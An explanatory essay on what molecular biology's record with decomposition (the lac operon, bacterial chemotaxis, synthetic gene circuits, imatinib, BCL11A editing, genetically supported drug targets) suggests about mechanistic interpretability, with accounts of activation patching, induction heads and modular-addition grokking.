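# What molecular biology's mixed record suggests about mechanistic interpretability's prospects

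## Why compare a neural network with a cell?

Molecular biology explains what living cells do in terms of the molecules inside them, above all DNA, RNA and proteins. Mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field of artificial intelligence research, tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and their interactions. Both rely on decomposition, which means dividing a system into parts, finding out what each part does, and showing how the parts together produce the system's behaviour. Biologists have studied cells this way since the middle of the twentieth century. Some of their explanations were good enough to predict and control what a cell does, but in other cases they divided the cell into parts and still could not explain it. Researchers have studied neural networks this way only since the late 2010s, so the older field's record is a useful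 guide to when the method works.

### Genes, proteins and switches

A gene is a stretch of DNA, a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit called nucleotides. Most genes hold the information for making a protein, and proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. MedlinePlus' *How Genes Work*, a primer from the US National Library of Medicine, describes two steps from gene to protein. In transcription, the cell copies the gene's sequence into a similar molecule, messenger RNA, which leaves the nucleus. In translation, a large molecular complex called the ribosome moves along the messenger RNA and adds one amino acid to a growing chain for each group of three nucleotides. The triplet CAC, for instance, codes for histidine. There are twenty kinds of amino acid, and their order determines how the finished chain folds and therefore what the protein can do.

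A liver cell and a brain cell carry the same genes but differ because each uses a different fraction of them at any time. Proteins called transcription factors do much of the controlling, by attaching to a gene's regulatory regions and raising or lowering its rate of transcription. Transcription factors are also made from genes, so one gene can regulate another, which can regulate a third or act back on the first. Biologists call a set of genes and proteins connected in this way a circuit. A famous early example is the lac operon, the switch for digesting lactose that François Jacob and Jacques Monod worked out in the bacterium *E. coli*.

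In *Mechanisms in Molecular Biology*, the philosopher of biology Tudor Baetu describes a circuit that controls inflammation. In a resting T-cell, a kind of white blood cell, a protein called IκB keeps the transcription factor NF-κB inactive by holding it outside the nucleus. Damage or infection sets off a chain of reactions that separates the two. NF-κB then enters the nucleus and raises the activity of many immune genes, some of whose products cause redness, swelling and fever. It also raises the production of IκB, which traps NF-κB again, and the inflammation dies down. Baetu compares this loop to a thermostat.

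Biologists reached that account in stages. To produce the response reliably, they grew T-cells in a dish and exposed them to a chemical trigger such as a bacterial toxin. They then interfered with the parts. Cells with a mutated IκB stayed active longer after the trigger, which showed that IκB was part of the off-switch. The last stage was recomposition, which meant putting the parts back together, in a test tube, a computer simulation or just a diagram, to show that they would produce the response. These stages are easiest if a cell consists of separate modules. In a handbook chapter with the same title as his book, Baetu describes that assumption as useful for making discoveries but increasingly doubtful, because mechanisms for quite different jobs turn out to share parts.

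The standard way to interfere with one part is to make a knockout, an organism or cell with a single gene disabled, and see what changes. To make a knockout mouse, researchers can replace the gene in embryonic stem cells with an inactive piece of DNA, inject those cells into early embryos, and crossbreed the offspring until both copies of the gene are missing from every tissue. The p53 gene, for example, codes for a protein that suppresses tumours by stopping cells from dividing, and mice without the gene develop tumours.

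If knocking out a gene removes a function, the gene was necessary for that function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology* (2005) pairs this with the opposite experiment, over-expression, in which researchers make a cell produce more of the gene's product than usual. If the activity rises too, the supply of that product was limiting it. Knockouts don't always reveal what a gene does. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), about 15 percent of mouse knockouts prevent the embryo from growing into an adult, which shows that the gene matters but makes it hard to learn what it does later in life. Other knockouts produce no observable change.

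### Neurons, heads and layers

A neural network is in effect a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

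Most of today's large language models are transformers, networks that treat text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and represent each token by a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers that alternate between two kinds. Attention layers move information between token positions. Each contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head has its own learned rule for which tokens to draw on and what to copy from them. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) contain the neurons and process each position separately. Every layer adds its results to the lists, and at the end the network converts the list at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

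Many neurons stand for more than one thing, which makes them inconvenient as parts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable and may extend over many neurons. The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A popular tool for separating them is a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. A circuit, in a network as in a cell, is a set of connected parts that is supposed to carry out one task. For example, InceptionV1's car detector takes input from features for windows and wheels, and its weights favour windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

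Plausible stories of this kind are easy to tell, so researchers test them by interfering with the network. In ablation, the counterpart of a gene knockout, the researcher overwrites the activation of one part with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and checks how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the result is hard to interpret because even a short prompt carries many facts at once. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" reflect that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence is about a location. If the network no longer answers "Rome" after an ablation, the loss of any of these facts could be the reason.

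Activation patching narrows this down by copying activity from one run into another. The researcher runs the network on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the activation of one chosen part with the saved one. If the score for "Paris" rises relative to the score for "Rome", that part carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The researcher repeats this for every part of interest. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching a part that only registers the language won't change the scores. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would be the way to find that part.

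The direction in which researchers copy activity between runs affects which parts they find. Take a clean prompt, on which the network shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Copying corrupted activity into the clean run ("noising") shows which parts are necessary for the behaviour, while copying clean activity into the corrupted run ("denoising") shows which parts are sufficient to restore it. Suppose part C produces the answer only when parts A and B are both working. Noising A alone breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, noising A alone does nothing, but denoising A alone restores the behaviour. In either case, a researcher who patches one part at a time in the wrong direction will find C but miss both A and B. A gene knockout resembles noising, so knocking out one gene at a time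 will miss both genes when either one is enough.

Patching results also hold only for the kinds of prompt tested, and they can depend on the procedure. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared methods on models of up to six billion parameters and found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and scoring the output could lead to different interpretations.

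### Two systems without a blueprint

One reason to compare a neural network with a cell is that they have similar origins. In evolution, mutations arise without regard to their usefulness, and those that help an organism reproduce tend to spread. In training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the network's error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Training is more directed than evolution, because the algorithm calculates the direction of each change. But both processes shape a system according to how well it performs. Nobody planned the internal arrangement of either system, and ordinarily neither process favours an arrangement that a person could follow.

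An engineer can learn how a car's brakes work from the design drawings. A trained neural network has no such drawings, even though people built it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) concludes that researchers should investigate sufficiently complex AI systems as they would organisms, rather than merely as technical artefacts.

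Interpretability researchers had by then been borrowing from biology for some years. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues, then at the AI company OpenAI, called their programme a "cellular biology of deep learning". They likened pictures of a network's features to the first views through a microscope, and used "circuit motif", a term from systems biology, for a pattern that recurs in many circuits. They also made three claims, modelled on Theodor Schwann's 1839 claims about cells: that features are the basic units of networks, that features connect into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Schwann was a candid choice of model, because two of his claims survive in modern cell theory but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

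Five years later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) put biology in the title of their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a lightweight production model from the AI company Anthropic. In one experiment they asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They found groups of features for Dallas, for Texas and for saying the name of a capital. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group weakened, the group for saying a capital changed little, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

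Lindsey and colleagues warned against taking the comparison with biology too literally, since cells are well defined and features, so far, are not. They also estimated that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is rough and reflects the judgement of the people who built the tool, but it is a reason to read the Dallas case as one of the successes rather than a typical result.

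Some researchers would rather model interpretability on physics. *Interpretability through two lenses*, a post from August 2025, contrasts the biological approach, which studies features and circuits, with a physical one. It argues that the biological approach turns up millions of features that can combine in an astronomical number of ways. Physicists faced a similar problem with gases and found that a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, summarise the motion of countless molecules. Perhaps a few quantities could summarise a network too. A commenter objected that such a quantity is useful only if someone can use it to steer the network easily and predictably, and that an average over millions of parameters will never explain why a single rhyming sentence gets past a model's safeguards. The objection seems right about narrow failures of that sort, but it matters less if the aim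 is to learn how networks in general change as they grow.

### Four tests of an explanation

The commenter's demand that an explanation be useful applies whichever science one prefers. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve a practical goal. In practice, this means at least four tests, and an explanation can pass one while failing another.

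An old mechanical thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts when they warm up. As the room cools, the strip bends until it touches a contact, which starts the boiler. As the room warms, the strip bends away and the boiler stops. This is a complete explanation by decomposition, but we still need a way to tell whether it is a good one.

One way to test an explanation is to use it to predict the result of an intervention that nobody has tried, because anyone can fit a story to results they have already seen. If the explanation is right, holding a warm cup against the strip should stop the boiler, even in a freezing room. Olah and colleagues set themselves the same standard for networks, that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if its weights are edited.

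The explanation should also hold in settings that nobody examined. Suppose the thermostat's owner studied it only on winter afternoons, but at night a timer runs the boiler regardless of what the strip does. The owner's explanation would be correct for the afternoons but fail at night, and more afternoon experiments would not reveal this. Similarly, findings from the p53 mice apply only partly to people. Losing the gene leads to tumours in both, but according to NHGRI the tumours appear in a different range of tissues in mice.

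It also matters how much of the effect the explanation accounts for. Suppose it is 5 degrees outside and 20 degrees in the room, and the room would settle at 18 with the boiler disconnected. The thermostat and boiler then account for 2 of the 15 degrees of difference, and the rest comes from the sun, the oven and the neighbours downstairs. The story about the metal strip is still true, but it explains little of the room's warmth. For a network, the corresponding measure is faithfulness, which is how closely a proposed circuit, run on its own, reproduces the whole network's behaviour on the task. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a check of this sort, overwriting everything outside the circuit with activity from corrupted prompts to see whether the behaviour survives.

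Finally, a good explanation lets someone build or repair the thing. A person who understands the thermostat can clean a corroded contact, or make a working thermostat out of a metal strip and a switch. Buying a new one also restores the heating, but requires no understanding of the old one. Biologists do the equivalent when they reconstitute a mechanism in a test tube. For networks, the standard example is *Curve Circuits* (2021), a study of the neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curved lines. The study sets the weights of an artificial version by hand, following its account of how the learned neurons work. The hand-made neurons responded to curves of many sizes and orientations in approximately the same way as the learned ones. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, meaning one that a wrong account would probably have failed.

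## Where did taking cells apart produce explanations that predict?

Molecular biologists have explained some systems well enough to predict what will happen when they change a part, and in a few cases to treat a disease. The earliest of these explanations came from studying bacteria, which multiply quickly and let researchers pick out one rare mutant from an enormous population.

### The lac operon

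*E. coli* can live on lactose if it makes two proteins: permease, which carries the sugar into the cell, and β-galactosidase, an enzyme that breaks it up. According to Macmillan's *Discovery of the lac System*, part of a genetics textbook, a cell makes more than a thousand times as much β-galactosidase with lactose present as without it. For decades nobody knew how a sugar had this effect.

Monod's group fed radioactive amino acids to bacteria and found the radioactivity in the enzyme that appeared afterwards. The cells were therefore building the enzyme from scratch, and lactose was not activating a stock of inactive enzyme, as one guess had it. Monod's Nobel lecture, *From enzymatic adaptation to allosteric transitions* (1965), describes how his group also tried many chemical relatives of lactose. Some that the enzyme could not break down were powerful inducers, meaning that they made the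 cell produce the enzyme. Others that it broke down easily had no such effect. The inducer therefore had to act on some other part of the cell, rather than by attaching to the enzyme, as another guess had it.

That part was a protein called the repressor. The genes for β-galactosidase, permease and a third protein lie side by side, next to a short stretch of DNA called the operator. When there is no lactose, the repressor binds to the operator and stops the cell from transcribing the three genes. When lactose arrives, the cell converts some of it into a related sugar, allolactose, which attaches to the repressor and changes its shape. The repressor then releases the DNA, and transcription begins. The operator and the genes it controls make up the operon.

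Jacob and Monod found the repressor by studying mutants that produce the enzymes with or without lactose. The mutated gene might make an inducer of its own, or the normal gene might make an inhibitor that the mutants had lost. A cell with both versions of the gene should produce the enzymes constantly in the first case, but only when lactose was present in the second. They and Arthur Pardee mated bacteria to create cells that briefly had both versions, and the normal version prevailed, which showed that it made an inhibitor.

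A repressor needs a target to act on, the operator, and a mutation in either one should leave the enzymes permanently on. To explain how the two faults can be told apart, Jacob, in *Genetics of the bacterial cell* (1965), used the analogy of a house where a transmitter keeps a door shut by sending a signal to the door's radio receiver. If the house has one transmitter and one door, a fault in either the transmitter or the receiver opens the door. If it has two doors, each with its own receiver, and two transmitters that both signal to both doors, a broken transmitter opens neither door because the other transmitter still works, but a broken receiver opens its own door.

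*E. coli* normally has only one copy of the lac region, so the Paris group put a second copy into the cell on a separate piece of DNA. They could then give each copy a different working enzyme gene, so β-galactosidase showed whether one copy was on and permease showed whether the other was. The table compares the predictions for bacteria without an inducer with the results in the Macmillan textbook for operator and repressor mutants.

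| Bacteria, with no inducer present | Prediction | β-galactosidase | Permease |
|---|---|---|---|
| One normal copy | Both off | Off | Off |
| One copy, broken repressor gene | Both on | On | On |
| One copy, broken operator | Both on | On | On |
| Two copies; the copy with the working permease gene has a broken repressor gene | Both off, because repressor from the other copy reaches it | Off | Off |
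| Two copies; the copy with the working β-galactosidase gene has a broken operator | β-galactosidase on, permease off | On | Off |

Jacob, Perrin and colleagues (1960) stated the operator prediction in *L'opéron* before giving their results. Their measurements didn't match the table exactly, because the broken operators left the genes only partly on. But the mutations affected only genes on the same piece of DNA, and genes on the other piece still needed the inducer to turn on.

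Up to this point, biologists had inferred the repressor and the operator from the behaviour of mutants. In 1966 Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill purified the repressor and showed that, in a test tube, it attached to DNA containing the operator and came off when they added IPTG, an artificial inducer. Gilbert's group later used an enzyme to digest the DNA around the repressor and recovered the short piece that the repressor had shielded. Each operator mutation changed the sequence of that piece, and a single altered nucleotide could be enough to disrupt the attachment. These results strongly support the original account because the chemistry could easily have contradicted the genetics.

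The repressor does not explain everything about the operon. As a doctoral student, Monod had noticed that bacteria given certain pairs of sugars grew in two bursts with a pause between them. If glucose is available, *E. coli* uses it first and leaves the lac genes inactive, as *Relatively slow stochastic gene-state switching in the presence of positive feedback* notes in its summary of the system. The repressor account is right for cells without glucose, but someone who knew only that account would wrongly expect cells with both glucose and lactose to switch the genes on.

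### Bacterial chemotaxis

*E. coli* finds food by swimming in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a new direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractant, such as an amino acid, is rising. To detect a rise across a wide range of concentrations, it must adjust to the current level, a process biologists call adaptation. After a sudden increase, the cell tumbles less for a while, then returns to its usual rate even though the attractant is still there.

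Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to a protein called CheY, which then makes the cell tumble. An attractant lowers the receptors' activity, so less CheY carries a phosphate and the cell keeps running. Two other proteins correct the receptors' activity. CheR raises it by adding small chemical tags called methyl groups, and CheB lowers it by removing them.

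Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed that the cell adapts because of the way these parts connect, whatever their exact amounts. In their model CheR adds methyl groups at a steady rate, but CheB removes them only from active receptors. When an attractant lowers the activity, CheB has less to work on while CheR carries on as before. Methyl groups build up, and the activity climbs until removal matches addition again. A simplified version fits on one line:

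rate of change of methyl groups = *r* − *bA*

Here *A* is the receptors' activity, *r* is the rate at which CheR adds methyl groups, and *b* depends on the amount of CheB. The level of methyl groups stops changing when *A* = *r*/*b*. The attractant's concentration does not appear in this result, so the activity must return to the same baseline however much attractant there is.

The equation also predicts the effects of changing the amounts of the proteins. More CheR raises *r*, which raises the baseline, and it can also change the speed of recovery. But activity should still return exactly to the cell's own baseline after each new dose of attractant. If adaptation instead depended on a careful balance between the reaction rates, changing the amount of one protein should stop activity from returning exactly to baseline.

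Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested this by systematically varying the concentrations of the chemotaxis proteins inside *E. coli*. The baseline and the adaptation time changed strongly, while the precision of adaptation did not. This is better evidence than general sturdiness would be, because the model predicted which quantities would change and which one would not.

Precise adaptation does not guarantee good navigation, though. *Robust Signal Processing in Living Cells* cites experiments in which doubling the amount of CheY, or of CheZ, another protein in the pathway, halved the bacteria's performance, measured by the size of the rings they formed as they spread through soft agar. The same diagram also does not fit every bacterium. *Bacillus subtilis* has two additional feedback loops, and the model in *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* predicts that these hold its baseline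 and adaptation time steady as well. A biologist who assumed it worked like *E. coli* would expect both to shift.

### Two circuits built from scratch

In January 2000 two groups published gene circuits they had designed and put into *E. coli*. Anyone who understands how repressors work should be able to combine them in a new circuit and predict what the cell will do.

In *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli* (2000), Gardner, Cantor and Collins built a switch from two repressors, each of which shuts off the gene for the other. If the first is plentiful, the cell cannot make the second, so it keeps making the first. The reverse state is just as stable. The cell should therefore stay in whichever state it was last pushed into, provided the two genes meet conditions that the group derived from a simple mathematical theory.

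McAdams and Arkin (2000) describe a version of the switch in which IPTG disabled one repressor and warmth disabled the other. After six hours with IPTG, all the cells were in one state, and they stayed there when the researchers removed it. Seven hours of warmth moved the whole population into the other state.

The other circuit, the repressilator, was meant to oscillate. It has three repressors in a ring, each of which shuts off the gene for the next. When the first becomes plentiful, the second runs low, so the third builds up and shuts off the first, and the cycle continues. The designers' equations showed that such a ring could also settle into a steady state. Oscillation was favored by strongly transcribed genes, tight repression, and proteins that decay about as fast as their messenger RNA. The designers therefore gave each repressor a tag that causes the cell to destroy it quickly.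 They also added a gene for a fluorescent protein so that they could watch the oscillations under a microscope.

The cells did glow brighter and dimmer, in a cycle of around two and a half hours, about three times as long as a cell took to divide. But the designers could detect oscillations in only about 40 percent of cells, and the timing was erratic. Sister cells that started in sync fell out of sync.

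Sixteen years later, Potvin-Trottier, Lord and colleagues (2016), in *Synchronous long-term oscillations in a synthetic gene circuit*, measured the original circuit again. They trapped bacteria in narrow channels and followed them for hundreds of generations, and this time every cell oscillated. The limited equipment of 2000 explained some of the apparent failure. The fluorescent protein used to track the rhythm had also caused some of the irregularity. Its gene sat on a separate ring of DNA, and moving it onto the ring that carried the repressor genes reduced the relative variation in peak height from 78 to 36 percent. The protein's destruction tag also interfered with how the cell broke down the repressors.

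The group then found that the circuit did not work quite as its designers had thought. The original equations describe a smooth wave, but in single cells each repressor built up, stopped being produced, and then thinned out until hardly any was left. Fast decay mattered less for this kind of cycle, so the group removed the tags that the designers had added to make the repressors decay faster. The cycle grew longer but only slightly more regular.

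According to their theory, the remaining irregularity arose at the end of the decline, when the chance loss of a few molecules decides when the next gene restarts. Measurements pointed to one repressor, TetR. The phase when TetR was scarce took up 27 percent of the cycle but contributed 44 percent of the variance. The group therefore gave the cells extra DNA sites to soak up stray TetR, so that the next gene restarted while more TetR was still present. The variance fell almost fourfold. Similar sites for the other two repressors made little difference, as the theory predicted. The improved circuit would run for about 18 cycles before drifting by half a cycle, and whole flasks of bacteria pulsed together without the cells signaling to each other.

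The designers of the repressilator advanced understanding by building a working clock in 2000, but their equations were partly wrong about how single cells would run it. A working machine is stronger evidence for the theory behind it when it works in the detail the theory predicted. The 2016 repair meets that standard, because the group knew which repressor to adjust and which two to leave alone.

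### Imatinib

Chronic myeloid leukaemia is a cancer of the cells that produce white blood cells. In about 95 percent of patients, according to the review *T315I*, two chromosomes have exchanged pieces, joining parts of two genes into one called BCR-ABL. The joined gene codes for a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins, and the kinase's activity makes the cells multiply. If this one enzyme sustains the disease, a drug that blocks it should control the disease.

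Imatinib is such a drug. The IRIS trial compared it with the older combination of interferon and cytarabine in 1,106 patients at an early stage of the disease. *Imatinib*, another review, reports that blood counts returned to normal in 95.3 percent of patients given the drug. In 73.8 percent, doctors could no longer find the abnormal chromosome in the bone marrow cells they examined. The benefit has lasted. *Molecular BCR::ABL1 Quantification and ABL1 Mutation Detection as Essential Tools* puts ten-year survival at 82 to 85 percent.

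Relapses gave better evidence than recoveries that imatinib works by blocking BCR-ABL. A drug may affect several proteins, so recovery alone would not prove which one matters. About 20 percent of patients developed resistance, and researchers found more than 90 different mutations in the kinase part of BCR-ABL. These mutations either disrupt the place where imatinib attaches or shift the enzyme into a shape that the drug fits badly. The best-known mutation, T315I, replaces a single amino acid at the binding site. If imatinib had worked through some other protein, such a small change to BCR-ABL should not have made the cancer resistant. Doctors can also use the mutation to choose the next drug. For T315I they use ponatinib, which still blocks the altered enzyme.

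BCR-ABL mutations do not account for all resistance. *Incidence and outcome of BCR‐ABL mutated chronic myeloid leukemia patients* reports that researchers have found them in at least half of the cases in which this class of drug fails. Other cancers become resistant by activating pathways that don't need BCR-ABL. *An Overview of Myeloid Blast-Phase Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* reports that most patients whose disease had already reached an advanced phase quickly became resistant. Early chronic myeloid leukaemia is unusually dependent on one protein, and drugs against another cancer-driving kinase, BRAF, work much better in some tumours than in others.

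### Editing the control of BCL11A

Sickle cell disease comes from a mutation in the gene for β-globin, a component of adult haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in red blood cells. The altered haemoglobin clumps together and bends the cells, which can then block small blood vessels and cause severe pain. Before birth, people use fetal haemoglobin, which contains no β-globin. Production mostly stops in infancy, but patients who keep making more of it tend to have milder disease.

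Genome-wide association studies compare DNA from many people to look for variants that go with a trait. Researchers used them to find that variants in the gene BCL11A go with higher fetal haemoglobin. The gene codes for a repressor that shuts off the genes for fetal haemoglobin. Lowering BCL11A should therefore bring fetal haemoglobin back and relieve the disease, even though the β-globin mutation remains.

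Disabling BCL11A throughout the body would be risky because other tissues use it too. But the cells that become red blood cells depend on a particular stretch of DNA, called an enhancer, to keep the gene active. *Gene Therapy of Beta Hemoglobinopathies* describes experiments in which researchers cut this enhancer where a transcription factor attaches. BCL11A levels fell, and the cells made the fetal globin again.

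The treatment based on this result is exagamglogene autotemcel, or exa-cel. Doctors collect blood-forming stem cells from the patient, and technicians use the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to cut the enhancer in those cells. The patient receives the edited cells after chemotherapy has cleared the old ones from the bone marrow. *CRISPR Technology* notes that the procedure does not correct the original mutation. *Emerging Therapies for Sickle Cell Disease* summarises early trial results in which 29 of 30 patients with enough follow-up had no severe pain crisis for at least 12 months. US regulators approved the treatment in December 2023.

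*The Journey of Gene Therapy in Sickle Cell Disease* notes that the thirty patients had severe disease, with repeated crises despite standard care, so a year without a crisis is hard to attribute to luck even in such a small group. Participants were between 12 and 35, and the trials excluded anyone with advanced organ damage, so it is less clear how well the result will carry over to other people. The good result in these patients matched the predicted mechanism, but that does not settle how much someone with years of accumulated damage would benefit.

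The treatment was already helping patients while biologists were still working out how cutting the enhancer silences BCL11A. A later study found that the enhancer helps hold the DNA in a loop that keeps the gene accessible, and that the cut destabilises the loop. The doctors needed to know only that the enhancer controls BCL11A in these cells and that BCL11A represses fetal haemoglobin.

### How often drug targets succeed

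Collecting cases like these can easily make decomposition look good. Drug development gives a fairer sample because companies also record their failures. Most drugs act on a chosen target, usually a protein, so each programme tests whether changing that one part will help with a particular disease. Only about 10 percent of programmes that reach human trials end in approval.

A drug programme is more likely to succeed when human genetics has already linked its target to the disease. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, matched 29,476 pairs of targets and diseases in a commercial database of drug programmes against databases of genetic findings. They counted a pair as genetically supported if researchers had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar trait. Supported programmes were 2.6 times as likely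 as the others to get from the first human trials to approval. The advantage was greatest in the middle and late stages, where trials test whether the drug works.

By a rough calculation, more than three quarters of programmes with genetic support still fail. Minikel and colleagues give a ratio rather than a success rate for these programmes, but they also report that about 7 percent of the pairs that reached human trials had genetic support. If 10 percent of all programmes succeed, a ratio of 2.6 implies that about 23 percent of supported programmes win approval, against 9 percent of the rest.

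Not every failure shows that biologists misunderstood the disease. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* attributes about half of drug failures to lack of efficacy and about a quarter to lack of safety. If a drug works as intended but damages the liver, that is only weak evidence against the explanation of the disease, though it does show that researchers knew too little about the other effects of the drug or its target. But candidates usually reach human trials only after promising results in cells or animals, so the success rate for all plausible ideas about targets must be lower than the rate in trials.

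Genetic evidence was stronger when researchers were more certain which gene was responsible. The ratio rose to 3.7 for inherited disorders caused by mutations in a single gene, and in association studies it rose with researchers' confidence about which gene a variant acted through. The size of the variant's effect made no detectable difference. A drug can change a protein far more than a common variant does, so a small genetic effect doesn't rule out a useful drug target. Statins are a standard example of a successful drug whose target shows only a modest effect in genetic studies. They lower cholesterol by blocking the protein made from a gene called HMGCR.

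Type 2 diabetes shows that knowing which genes influence a disease is not enough to know where to intervene. Minikel and colleagues counted 19 genes behind single-gene forms of diabetes or related syndromes, and four of them were targets of marketed drugs. Association studies had linked 862 genes to the disease, but only three more targets of marketed drugs had support from those studies alone. Companies have not tried most of the other genes as drug targets, so these counts don't show how many would fail.

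One weakness of the 2.6 figure is that researchers discovered most of the genetic links after the drug programmes had started. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* argues that earlier estimates of the same kind, which share this weakness, do not show how much a company would gain by choosing targets on genetic grounds from the start. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved*, partly answered this objection by finding that links to single-gene disorders also predicted later successes. Outsiders could not easily check the 2024 analysis because it relied on proprietary data, but *ct-validation*, a software package from 2026, now offers an open version of the method.

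### What the successes have in common

None of the explanations does equally well on all four tests.

| Case | Predicts a new intervention | Holds in other settings | Accounts for how much | Allows building or repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lac operon | Yes, in bacteria with two copies | Not when glucose is present | Most of a thousandfold change, if there is no glucose | Yes, binding and release with purified parts |
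| Chemotaxis | Yes, when protein levels change | Only partly in *B. subtilis* | Precise adaptation, but not overall navigation | Not part of the 1999 test |
| Toggle switch and repressilator | Yes, including which repressor needed adjusting | The improved clock kept its 14-generation cycle from 25 to 37°C | All the cells in the toggle; a visible rhythm in 40 percent of cells in the first repressilator | Yes |
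| Imatinib | Yes, and resistance mutations confirmed the target | Much less well in advanced disease | No abnormal chromosome found in 74 percent of patients | Yes, control of the disease |
| BCL11A | Yes, from gene variant to edited cells | Uncertain for patients outside the trials | No severe crises for a year in 29 of 30 patients | Yes, by a route around the mutation |

The column about other settings is the weakest, partly because people usually apply an explanation to new settings only after they have started to rely on it. Glucose, a different bacterium and an advanced cancer each add something that the original account leaves out, but they don't make it false.

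In all five cases a few parts had large effects, and researchers could change one of them while leaving most of the others alone. They could often do this very precisely because the parts act by fitting together. One altered nucleotide can stop the lac repressor from attaching to the operator, and one altered amino acid can prevent imatinib from binding to BCR-ABL. The researchers also had an output they could measure without much argument, such as the amount of an enzyme, the glow of a cell or the number of pain crises. Testing the same ideas on a poorly defined trait would have been much harder.

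The two medical cases were also easier because both diseases begin with a single genetic change, whereas common diseases such as type 2 diabetes rarely do. Researchers also already knew what a little less BCL11A protein would do, from people with different variants of the gene.

Good experimental design mattered too. In the lac experiments, breaking a diffusible repressor or a fixed operator would have the same effect in a cell with one copy of the lac genes, but different effects in a cell with two. Alon and colleagues varied protein levels because a robust mechanism would respond differently from a finely balanced one. Both groups were lucky to have systems that allowed a decisive experiment, but they also had to work out which experiment that was. Breaking each part in turn would have shown Jacob and Monod that the repressor gene and the operator both mattered, but not which sent the signal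 and which received it.

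## Which circuit explanations of neural networks pass the same tests?

A few circuit explanations of neural networks let researchers predict what a network will do after they change it. The most complete ones date from 2021 to 2023 and cover small networks or a single kind of sentence. Since 2025 researchers have also traced circuits in a commercial language model, but they can explain much less of what happens inside it.

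### Induction heads

Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads in 2021, in language models that had two attention layers and no MLPs. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Aunt Sally" has already appeared and the text has reached "Aunt" again, the head raises the score for "Sally". It depends on another head in an earlier layer. On the tokens "Aunt", "Sally", "phoned", "Aunt", the circuit works like this:

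1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the next one. The numbers at "Sally" now also record that the token before it was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head compares the current token with these records. The record at "Sally" matches, so the head takes most of its information from that position.
3. The head copies "Sally" to the output, which raises that token's score.

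The circuit also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, which are very unlike ordinary training text.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads produce much of a language model's in-context learning, its ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This gap grew abruptly early in training, in the same short period when induction heads formed.

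Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues tested the link by changing the architecture. An attention head compares the current token with a possible source token, and it has no access to the token before the source unless an earlier head has copied that information across. A one-layer transformer therefore can't form induction heads, and one-layer models did show little in-context learning. The new architecture let each head include information about the preceding token in its comparison. If induction heads were responsible for in-context learning, this change should let one-layer models learn from context and might let deeper models start to do so earlier in training, and both happened.

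Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models also eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The group did not run these ablations on its largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence there is mostly correlational. One induction head in a 40-layer model also helped translate between English, French and German. That makes a wider role plausible, but a few examples can't show how much in-context learning these heads account for.

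How induction heads work is well established, but later results show that their importance varies from one model to another. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that disabling 1 percent of induction heads substantially reduced models' ability to pick up a task from a few examples. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight of the small open models it examined. Disabling the strongest one clearly affected copying in three of them but had little or no effect in the GPT-2 family, and disabling the MLP in the same layer did at least comparable damage.

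### Modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. Sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 50 is 150 − 113 = 37. The network was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised those and failed on the rest, but after around 10,000 passes through the training data it became almost perfect on the sums it had never seen. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

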